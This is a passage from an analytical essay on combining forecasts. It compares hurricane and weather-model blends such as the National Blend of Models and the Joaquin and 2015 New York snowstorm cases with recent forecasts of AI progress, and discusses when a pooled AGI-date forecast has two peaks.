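| US global model (GFS) | 46 | 129 | 362 | 78 | 159 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 87 | 49 |

The European model comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The simple consensus beat it in four of the five columns but lost to it in the Atlantic at five days, where the GFS had a very large average error. A plain average does not adjust for a model that performs badly for a season. The corrected consensus does, and it beat the simple one in every column.

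That advantage may not last. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the simple consensus was slightly the better of the two at longer ranges in the Atlantic. This is another example of the forecast combination puzzle, in a field where far more forecasts have been checked against outcomes than in AI forecasting. The same seasons also support blending in general, since the best individual model, the European one, had about 5% less skill than the consensus methods.

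Google DeepMind's AI model had the smallest error in four columns, but the figure is itself an average over many runs of the model, so it does not show a single run beating the blends. It also covers only one season, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to have similar errors, so 49 forecasts contain much less information than 49 separate storms would. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to September 6, 2026, DeepMind's model had been about as accurate as the official forecasts of wind strength, while the corrected consensus, which is a blend, had done best.

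Forecasters look at all of these methods before issuing the official forecasts, which beat the simple consensus in every column. The official forecasts also change less from one to the next than those of the European model, the GFS or either consensus, and forecasters value this because the public can't plan around a track that keeps moving. The official forecast can be accurate even when the models disagree. For Hurricane Melissa in 2025, the models were far apart and the steering winds were weak, but the official forecast made four days before landfall in Jamaica missed the track by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from the National Hurricane Center.

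### The National Blend of Models

For everyday weather, the National Weather Service runs a much larger blend. It draws on more than a hundred models and produces both single values and probabilities, according to the agency's *National Blend of Models*. *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) explains that the blend is now the official forecast for four to seven days ahead across most of the United States, with only minor edits by people.

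For temperature, wind and other quantities that observations measure well, the system tracks each model's errors over roughly the last 60 to 120 days. It uses those errors to correct each model's current forecast for recent bias and to give more weight to the models that have been more accurate. For visibility and snow accumulation, no analysis is reliable enough to learn from, so forecasters and researchers chose fixed weights by judgment, choices that Manikin and Rudack call "very subjective".

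The learned corrections can be out of date. When the first heat wave of the year arrives, they are still based on errors the models made in late winter and spring. In one case they raised forecasts that were already very hot.

Until recently, the blend calculated its single values and its probabilities separately, with different weights, and the two could contradict each other. In one snowfall forecast, the single value was above the 99th percentile of the blend's distribution at 777 of 8,309 sites. The blend also used the mean of the distribution as its wind forecast, which flattened extremes. Its 33-hour forecast for Melissa, which became a Category 5 hurricane, had a top wind speed under 40 knots, well below the 64-knot threshold for a hurricane.

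Version 5.0, scheduled for April 2026, takes most single values from the distribution itself. For wind, it uses past weather to choose a percentile that is more likely to be right than the mean, and for hurricanes it adds wind data from the National Hurricane Center.

### Hurricane Joaquin

At the end of September 2015, Hurricane Joaquin was strengthening near the Bahamas and the models disagreed about where it would go next. Most predicted that it would turn towards the US coast, but the European model predicted that it would head out to sea. The split also appeared within ensembles. In one set of 60 runs started on September 29, nearly half ended in landfall on the US east coast and the rest went out into the Atlantic.

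The official track ran between the two groups. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Joaquin Discussion Number 11* (2015), issued on the morning of September 30, the forecaster wrote that the track leaned towards the majority but lay east of the consensus "out of deference to the ECMWF". The track's five-day position was about 50 nautical miles off the coast of Delaware. A day later, several models had moved east. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Joaquin Discussion Number 15* (2015), the official track was west of every consensus and still east of the models that predicted landfall. The forecaster had moved it only slightly in case the next runs changed again.

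The map showed the public the usual cone around the official track. The cone's width comes from the center's average errors over the previous five years and is the same for every storm. Henson (2015) pointed out in *Why Did the ECMWF Forecast Joaquin So Well?* that the cone didn't show how starkly the leading models differed.

The written messages were much better. In them, forecasters wrote that confidence was low, that anything from a direct hit by a major hurricane to a track far out at sea was possible, and that it was too early to discuss specific effects on the United States. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Joaquin Discussion Number 10* (2015) also noted that the outcome seemed to depend on how far southwest the storm moved in the next 36 to 48 hours. The center sent a research jet to sample the surrounding air and arranged extra weather balloons. By Friday, October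 2, the models' forecasts agreed.

Hurricane Joaquin went further southwest than most forecasts had predicted, battered the Bahamas for days and sank the cargo ship El Faro with its crew of 33. It then turned northeast and never reached the US mainland. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Franklin, 2016) gives the official forecasts an average error of 361 nautical miles at four days and 450 at five, more than double the usual figures. Joaquin was largely responsible for the gap between the European model's five-day error for the whole Atlantic season, 143 nautical miles, and the simple consensus's, 257.

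Averaging disagreeing forecasts was only part of the problem in forecasting Hurricane Joaquin. Brennan, Penny and Majumdar (2016), in *An Analysis of Model Track Forecast Errors in Hurricane Joaquin (2015)*, found that most of the models failed to bring the storm far enough south at the start. Because those models shared this error, no average of them could have removed it.

The two groups of tracks did correspond to two ways the atmosphere could develop. Alaka, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Track Uncertainty in High-Resolution HWRF Ensemble Forecasts of Hurricane Joaquin*, reran the forecasts with 20 members from each of four starting times and compared the members that predicted the storm would hit the coast with those that correctly predicted it would go out to sea. The groups diverged because of the surrounding air, in particular how quickly large weather systems over North America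 and the Atlantic moved. The storm's own structure and exact starting position made little difference.

Joaquin alone is weak evidence for simply trusting the European model. Henson notes that it and the GFS had been virtually tied on hurricane tracks from 2011 to 2014, and eight months before Joaquin, forecasters trusted the European model and made a badly wrong forecast for New York.

### The New York snowstorm

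On January 26 and 27, 2015, a storm moved up the northeast coast of the United States. Forecasters called it "potentially historic" and predicted around two feet of snow or more for New York City. The city closed its subway because of approaching snow for the first time. Otto, in *Mid-Atlantic to Northeast Major Winter Storm*, reports that airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights and that the storm then passed 50 to 100 miles further east than expected. New York had 5 to 10 inches of snow, while Worcester, Massachusetts, had a record 34.5 inches.

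The models had disagreed here too. The European model and one American model predicted heavy snow for the city. The GFS, British and Canadian models put the storm's centre further out. "Everyone went with the Euro and it was wrong," the meteorologist Rob Carolan said in Insurance Journal's *New York City Blizzard Proves Dud as Weather Forecasters Miss Mark* (2015).

The European centre's ensemble was less certain than its main forecast. In a review of the storm, ECMWF reports that on January 25 the ensemble gave both New York and Boston more than an 80% chance of about a foot of snow. In later runs, Boston's chance of exceptional snow rose, while New York's chance of heavy snow fell to 60% and then 40%. A 40% chance of a foot was a reasonable forecast for New York, which got somewhat less. The meteorologist Cliff Mass (2015) published the Weather Service ensemble's forecasts for New York,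 which also varied widely, with some members as high as 35 to 40 inches.

The snow had a sharp western edge close to the city. "So a small error in storm track meant a big error in snowfall," the atmospheric scientist Adam Sobel told Climate Central. The possible tracks may have formed a single cluster a hundred miles wide, which an average would have described fairly well. But a track on one side of that cluster would have buried the city in snow, while a track on the other side would have barely disrupted it. A forecast can therefore have one peak for causes and two for effects, and an average that works for the causes may be useless for the effects.

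Louis Uccellini, the director of the National Weather Service, blamed the way meteorologists had communicated the forecast and wouldn't call the forecast itself wrong. He said the service had to get better at conveying uncertainty. Even with better communication, the city might still have closed the subway, because a 40% chance can be enough to justify an expensive precaution, as with the early and late arrival of AI. But officials would have known they were taking a precaution, and residents would have been less surprised by an ordinary snowfall.

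### Showing the groups

Forecasters can keep a split visible by sorting the ensemble members into scenarios. ECMWF groups its members into at most six clusters by their large-scale pressure patterns over Europe and the North Atlantic. For each cluster, it publishes the number of members and a map of the member closest to the cluster's centre. That map shows weather the model actually produced, whereas an averaged map can contain a weak storm halfway between two strong ones.

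A clustering algorithm that has to divide members into two groups will also do so when there is no gap between them. The averages of the upper and lower halves of a bell curve, for example, lie 1.6 standard deviations apart, although the curve has only one peak. Finding two clusters is therefore weak evidence of two distinct futures unless someone also checks that few members lie in between, or finds a physical cause as Alaka and colleagues did.

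A probability map shows the chance of an event, such as a foot of snow or hurricane-force winds, at every place. It would have served New York well. But it treats each place separately, so it doesn't show which outcomes occur together. Suppose a map gives each of four stretches of coast a 10% chance of a direct hit. The chance that at least one is hit is 40% if the storm can hit only one of them, but 10% if it hits all four in the same 10% of ensemble members.

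Just and colleagues changed the forecasting software so that the spread of the ensemble determines which kinds of weather the forecast can include. The forecast now allows both rain and snow at elevations between a low and a high estimate of the snow level. The site at 5,000 feet then gets a chance of each, and the forecast for Dallas becomes partly cloudy with a 30% chance of rain and a low of 28°F. Just and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 papers, in which nearly all the studies found that people make better decisions, trust the forecast more or understand it better when it includes probabilities.

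Another remedy is to keep the ensemble mean's placement of rain and snow but restore the heavier and lighter amounts found in the individual forecasts, as maps in the latest version of the National Blend do. This corrects the extremes that averaging flattens, but it doesn't help when a storm's two possible tracks are far apart.

### AI models and the blurred forecast

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and the first successful ones unintentionally produced forecasts resembling an ensemble mean. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, to minimise the squared error of its forecasts. Because the mean minimises squared error, this training favours a blurred average of everything that might happen over a realistic map of one possibility. At longer ranges, such a model does very well on average error but produces smooth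 maps with weakened storms.

Newer models produce ensembles. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later, then repeats the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Starting from different noise gives a different but equally realistic forecast. GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, height and lead time.

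ECMWF took another route with the ensemble version of its AI model, AIFS, which it put into daily use in July 2025. It trained the model on a version of the continuous ranked probability score. For an ensemble, this score is

average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of members

A lower score is better. The second term rewards spread, so an ensemble whose members all crowd around the average loses that credit. If the uncertainty is a bell curve with standard deviation s, an ideal large ensemble has an expected score of 0.56s, while one whose members all sit at the mean gets 0.80s. Squared error, applied to each member separately, would have ranked the second ensemble as better. The score that people chose for training these models therefore determined whether the forecasts would be blurred.

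DeepMind's hurricane model belongs to the newer kind. CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, reports that the model uses Functional Generative Networks and outperformed most of the available guidance in the Atlantic in 2025, including consensus methods. Its successful hurricane tracks were still averages, but this kind of model lets forecasters go back to the individual members when the average makes no sense.

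In December 2025 the US weather agency NOAA introduced a hybrid ensemble that pools 31 members from an AI model with 31 from its physics-based model. NOAA reported that the hybrid consistently did better than either model's ensemble alone. This fits the fact that averaging reduces error more when the forecasts' errors are less correlated, since a model trained on past weather and a model that solves physical equations are likely to make different errors.

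### How far this applies to forecasts of AI

Weather forecasters can check a method on hundreds of cases. Between 2020 and 2024, the National Hurricane Center graded 531 five-day track forecasts in the Atlantic alone. AGI will arrive at most once, so anyone who weights forecasts of its date has no such record to learn from and is in the same position as the people who chose the National Blend's weights for snow accumulation. Benchmark scores and other short-term questions do provide outcomes, but weights based on them can go out of date, as the blend's corrections do in the first heat wave.

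The share of forecasts that predict an outcome is also a weaker guide to its probability when the forecasters are people. If 20 of 50 ensemble members predict a foot of snow, a forecaster can reasonably start from a 40% chance, because every member applies the same well-tested equations to a starting state that fits the observations, and past cases show whether such shares are reliable. If 20 of 50 experts expect AGI by 2035, that does not make the chance 40%. Their forecasts are not a random sample of possible futures, and inviting more economists or engineers would change the share. The formula for the ensemble mean fails for the same reason, since it requires the truth to behave like one more member of the ensemble.

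People also read each other's forecasts. The European model's track for Joaquin didn't shift towards the coast to match the other models' tracks. Only the people who wrote the official forecast deferred to other forecasts. Agreement between weather models is therefore better evidence than agreement between AI forecasters who defer to each other. But the weather models still mostly made the same mistake about Joaquin's first two days.

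The habit of looking at individual forecasts before averaging them carries over well to AI forecasting. An organiser can check whether the forecasts fall into groups, publish each group's size and one real forecast from it, and ask what the groups disagree about. For the New York snowstorm, the useful calculation was to work out the snowfall from each possible track and count how many tracks brought heavy snow to the city. An AI panel could likewise work out a date from each forecaster's full set of assumptions. Averaging the assumptions first would give a single date and hide how much that date depends on them.

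Joaquin's forecasters also had time to wait after publishing a poor compromise track. They knew which movement of the storm to look for, expected to see it within two days, and had no hurricane watch for the US coast due before then. AI forecasters may lack this advantage, since preparations for AI that take years leave much less time to wait.

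## Do the errors of AI forecasters cancel? The record so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but many smaller forecasts about AI benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical problems have been resolved since 2025. They show whether forecasters' errors fall on both sides of the outcome, which is necessary for averaging to cancel them.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

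In October 2026 Todd compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, AI experts, the public and the heads of AI companies had predicted. Todd had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and graded those forecasts too. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

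| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
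| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that might each take a PhD student several days. When LEAP first asked about it in 2025, the best AI scored 19%. Todd's forecast of 32% was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of that year. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert on the panel expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. AI overtook the 2030 forecasts of more than three quarters of the experts four years early, and no way of averaging the experts' answers would have come close to the actual result.

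*AI 2027* did better than most. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues, who include two of its authors and so were partly assessing their own work, estimated that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. If that pace had been steady since publication in April 2025, then by mid-August 2026 events had reached the point the scenario put in spring or early summer 2026. A milestone set for December 2027 would then arrive between March 2028 and January 2029. The scenario's authors should have expected a modest delay, because its dates were close to their modes, not their medians, which were later. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, as the table shows.

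Grading forecasts before their deadline overstates the share that were too low. A new record in July can show that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but nobody can show that one was too high until the year ends. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too optimistic, but it couldn't yet be graded in October. Early grading doesn't explain why the FrontierMath forecasts were too low, because a score of 94% leaves almost no room for any forecast to be too high.

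### Halfway between two trends

Todd attributes the misses to blending two trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue or progress would return to the older, slower one. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so they were too low.

Todd had, in effect, averaged two scenarios before any survey organiser averaged forecasts. Suppose the slow trend would take a benchmark score to 30% and the fast one to 70%, and a forecaster considers them equally likely. As with the averaged snowfall forecast, the midpoint of 50% has a lower expected squared error than either 30% or 70%, but it is certain to be wrong by 20 points. If the same trend drives ten benchmarks, the ten midpoint forecasts will all miss in the same direction.

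When every forecaster on a panel says 50%, the panel looks unanimous, but averaging doesn't improve the forecast because the average is also 50%. Ten misses in the same direction would look like bias, even though every forecaster may have weighed the evidence fairly.

The forecaster could instead have written down both figures, 30% and 70%, with even odds. That forecast is easier to correct. FrontierMath scores at the end of 2025 were already above Todd's blended figure for a year later, which would have been a good reason to drop the 30% figure. Todd corrected the mistake around then and reports that later forecasts were more accurate.

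Todd also mentions the mistake of using the wrong scale. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath scores roughly doubled between LEAP's first survey and the end of 2025, from 19% to 40%. Over another period of the same length, someone who thinks in percentage points would expect a rise to 61%, while someone who thinks in doublings would expect 80%. Doubling has to stop near 100%, but at low scores the wrong scale can make a forecast much too slow even if the forecaster has picked the right trend.

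The experts LEAP surveyed expected METR's time horizon to follow the slow trend through 2026. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours at 80% success, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports similar medians of 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The horizon on record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, so the experts' median implies a doubling about every seven months. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo uses, the horizon would reach 6.4 hours by December 31, close to Todd's own forecast of 6.

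METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8 was already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left. The three groups' medians were within half an hour of each other, so combining them could hardly have changed the result. But one measurement is weak evidence about a trend, and this one came from a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which Lifland and colleagues judged to be above Anthropic's long-run trend on a general index of capability.

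The experts also seem to have expected progress to slow. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes one and a quarter doublings in three to four years, or more than two years per doubling. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert made both forecasts. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

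### A tournament that closed before ChatGPT

An older set of forecasts gives a broader test because it covers other technologies as well as AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. They worked in teams over four months, earned rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning, and stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

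In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released its review of the 38 out of 172 questions that had known outcomes. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that two groups had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
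| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. On the olympiad question, the midpoint of their forecasts is about 5%, which gives a Brier score of 0.89, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

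Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The participants therefore didn't underestimate technology in general, but on each of these questions, as on AI, both groups erred in the same direction. Opposite errors on AI and hydrogen offset each other in a summary of the tournament, but that doesn't make the forecast of either one more accurate.

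Over all 38 questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, although a sample of educated members of the public did much worse. The median removed errors peculiar to individuals and kept the ones they shared, as the arithmetic of shared bias predicts.

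The median forecast may have beaten a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, but it did not beat one that extended current trends. Both rules were easier to apply successfully because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, many AI forecasters chose not to extend the trend in 2025.

Discussion made the superforecasters agree more. Hadshar reports that the spread of their estimates for the date of "advanced AI" shrank by 38% over the four months, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The tournament defined advanced AI by four tests, including a two-hour Turing test. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. So the group that converged also gave lower probabilities to the progress that followed than the experts did. Only nine AI experts answered the question, so this is only suggestive, but it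 is a reason not to treat convergence as evidence of accuracy.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it by 2030 and by 2040, and their answers varied widely. For 2030 the median was 20%, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 50%. For 2040 the median was 60%, and the middle half ran from 30% to 81%.

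On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours while researchers passed ideas between teams of agents (Metz, *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*). LEAP's question covered AI either solving a problem or assisting with it, so the human help doesn't change the answer.

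| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040: forecast | 30% | 60% | 81% |
| By 2040: Brier score | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| By 2030: forecast | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| By 2030: Brier score | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The median scored better than the worst forecasts and worse than the best ones, as it must on a single yes-or-no question. The outcome counts as either 0 or 1, so all the probabilities err in the same direction, whereas date forecasts can fall on both sides of the true date. One yes-or-no question can show how much worse a split panel's median scores than its best forecasts, but only a series of them can show whether errors cancel.

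Sharpening the forecasts with Neyman and Roughgarden's exponent of 1.73 would have raised their average Brier score from 0.40 to 0.48, which is worse. The 60% forecast becomes 67%, which improves its score from 0.16 to 0.11, but the 20% forecast becomes 8%, which worsens its score from 0.64 to 0.84. This is only one test, because the same event settled both deadlines.

The scores for 2030 understate how surprising the proof was, because it arrived roughly a year after the survey. A 20% chance spread evenly over the five years or so to the end of 2030 is about 4% a year, and Todd had given only a 7% chance by December 2027. But scoring this question in 2026 favours forecasts of fast progress, because only a "yes" could settle it before the 2030 or 2040 deadline.

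Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which AI researchers' median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. AI solved one 21 months later. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the survey, which is the latest in the series that includes the 2023 survey. It was published only in September 2026. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 answers. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

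In the same survey, researchers forecast that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Such machines should be able to solve open mathematical problems, since proving theorems is a task, yet the researchers' median date for that was 12 years later. Using the date from their general forecast for mathematics would have made the error 12 years smaller.

Some people did expect it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". In a survey, a lone forecast like Schmidt's would have had almost no effect on the median.

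### Forecasts that came too early

Other well-known forecasts were too high. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had pictured all radiologists as being like one former student who only read scans. Computers did learn to read scans, but the forecast failed because it did not account for how employers would respond.

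AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. By September, five had come due and four of those had failed: Hinton's, Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, the olympiad gold medal, came true. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so we can't infer much about forecasters in general from this failure rate. But the company leaders' errors did have the opposite sign from the panels' errors, which is when averaging can help.

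But a few chief executives would barely change the result of a survey that counts every respondent equally. In their written reasons, some LEAP experts cited Amodei's missed prediction about code and Musk's repeated promises of self-driving cars as grounds for expecting slower progress. This led experts who were already underestimating progress to underestimate it further, although it is sensible to discount people who have been wrong before.

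Forecasts about the economy have held up better. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Hanania argued in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (November 2026) that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes the lack of visible growth and job losses more puzzling. Chivers reported in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) that economists have mostly doubted that AI explains rising unemployment among graduates, but are starting to take the possibility of disruption seriously.

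These successes deserve only modest credit. A forecast that little will change is usually right over a year or two, as the tournament's no-change rule showed. The effects may also be too small to detect. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, respondents to the survey by Karger and colleagues expected moderate AI progress to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in GDP. LEAP's median forecast that white-collar jobs will grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, against 6.8% on the recent trend, is a better test, but the forecast period has four years left.

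### A survey in which errors did cancel

The best evidence that AI forecasters' errors can cancel comes from a survey that the AI Digest website ran around the start of 2025. It asked 421 people to forecast figures for the end of that year. Every question had the same fixed deadline, so early grading could not bias the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes.

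| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

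Two medians were almost exact, three were too low and two were too high. The ranges were reasonable too. About a third of respondents gave 80% confidence ranges, and averaged over the seven questions, 77% of those ranges contained the answer. Revenue was the exception, at 58%. Many respondents extrapolated from revenue doubling or tripling each year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

The FrontierMath result is a clear case of bracketing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The two groups' combined forecast was nearly perfect. Their errors had opposite signs because the earlier group hadn't seen o3's result and the later group overreacted to it.

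These forecasters were unusual. Half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, and most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. They predicted a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd, forecasting months later, predicted for the end of 2026. Different starting figures may explain part of that gap, since OpenAI reported a higher score for o3 than Epoch AI measured. Within the survey, people with shorter timelines gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were about equally accurate. So whether errors cancel seems to depend a good deal on who is in the group, because a panel that mostly assumes the slow trend has few people to offset its errors.

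### One trend, few tests

Several misses in the same direction are weak evidence that forecasters are biased if the questions are related. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon, the Navier–Stokes proof and AI companies' revenue all depend on how fast AI is improving. If forecasters were unbiased and ten questions were independent, the chance that all ten would come out faster than the median would be 1 in 1,024. If one trend settled all ten, it would be one in two. The formula for correlated forecasters also applies to questions, and with a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, ten questions provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

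The timing of the forecasts is somewhat better evidence that forecasters systematically underestimate the speed of progress. The tournament closed in 2022, the researchers answered in December 2024, and LEAP ran its surveys in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Forecasters had time to learn between these dates, yet each time most of them again expected progress to be slower than it was. In the researcher surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. A group that uses its evidence well should be as likely to revise its date later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction, whether earlier or later, would happen by chance one time in four, so these revisions are only weak evidence.

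The parts of a blended model can share an error in the same way. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model from 2020 took a weighted average of five guesses at the computing power AGI would need, then estimated when companies would have that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of the model's assumptions held up well, but that its central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so this is still an opinion. But like the AI Futures Project's three methods, all five guesses depended on one estimate of how fast usable computing power would grow, and averaging them could not correct an error in that estimate.

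### Which approach the record supports

On questions about AI's abilities, the record mostly supports keeping scenarios separate. Even if progress had fallen back to the slower trend, writing down both the fast and slow trends would have been better than averaging them, because forecasts halfway between would have been too high on one benchmark after another. By contrast, advice to trust the most bullish forecasters relies on hindsight. In 2016, following it would have meant accepting Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists.

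Plain averaging can still improve on the typical forecaster. The tournament's median was much more accurate than the typical participant, and the AI Digest's respondents did well as a group. Averaging failed when nearly everyone on a panel erred in the same direction.

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy has less support on AI than in geopolitics. Superforecasters have the best general records, so an organiser would naturally have given them extra weight, but they were less accurate on AI than the experts. Short-run accuracy in the tournament also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so it couldn't show whose long-term views to trust. Weights based on accuracy on AI questions might do better, but if those questions all follow one trend, the weights will mostly favour whoever guessed that trend.

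A broad distribution gives some protection against error if it extends early enough. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 90% range of 2035 to 2120 for advanced AI. Even this 85-year range will miss if a system passes the four tests before 2035. Scenarios can also be too conservative. *AI 2027* predicted unusually fast progress when it came out, yet Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 was about 70% higher than the scenario's figure for the leading company.

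## Do forecasts of AI have two peaks?

Todd's benchmark forecasts fell between two distinct trends, but forecasts of AGI may not split in the same way. "Bimodal" can mean that forecasters form two camps, that their pooled curve has two peaks, or that one person expects one of two quite different dates, and the evidence differs for each meaning.

### How far apart two forecasts must be

Suppose two forecasters each give a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. One curve's centre is d years before a certain date, and the other's is d years after it. At that date, the linear pool has either the top of a single hump or the bottom of a dip, depending on whether the curve bends down or up. The second derivative measures the bend, and at the midpoint it has the same sign as

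d²/σ² − 1

The curve bends up, leaving a dip, only if d is larger than σ. The centres are 2d apart, so an equal pool of two such forecasts has two peaks only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

For forecasts centred on 2030 and 2050, d is ten years.

| Standard deviation of each forecast | Height of the pooled curve in 2040, relative to its peaks | Chance of AGI from 2036 to 2044 |
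|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Under 1% | 2% |
| 5 years | 27% | 11% |
| 7 years | 71% | 17% |
| 9 years | 97% | 19% |
| 10 years | One flat hump | 19% |

At ten years, 2040 is about as likely as 2030 or 2050, although the forecasters still disagree by 20 years.

Camps of unequal size need to be further apart than equal ones to produce two peaks. If each forecast has a standard deviation of seven years, the smaller camp needs at least about a quarter of the weight to produce its own peak. A few dissenters with late dates would just lengthen the tail.

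Most forecasts of AGI are also lopsided, with an early peak and a long tail, which makes a second peak much harder to produce. A log-normal curve has roughly this shape. It becomes a bell curve if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the years from now. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1 on that scale (in natural logarithms) and a median ten years away, its middle 80% runs from about 3 to 36 years, which is narrower than Ord's forecast. A curve of this width peaks only 37% of the way to its median, so a forecast with a median 20 years away peaks just over seven years away.

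Two such curves produce two peaks in an equal pool only if the later median is nearly 50 times as far away as the earlier one. If one median is four years away, the other has to be almost 200 years away. Two realistic forecasts can therefore differ by decades and still produce a pooled curve with one peak.

The number of peaks can depend on the chart's time axis. If the medians are 5 and 50 years away, the pooled forecast has two shallow peaks on a logarithmic axis but only one on a linear axis. Anyone who reports a second peak should say which axis they used.

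### Turning three answers into a curve

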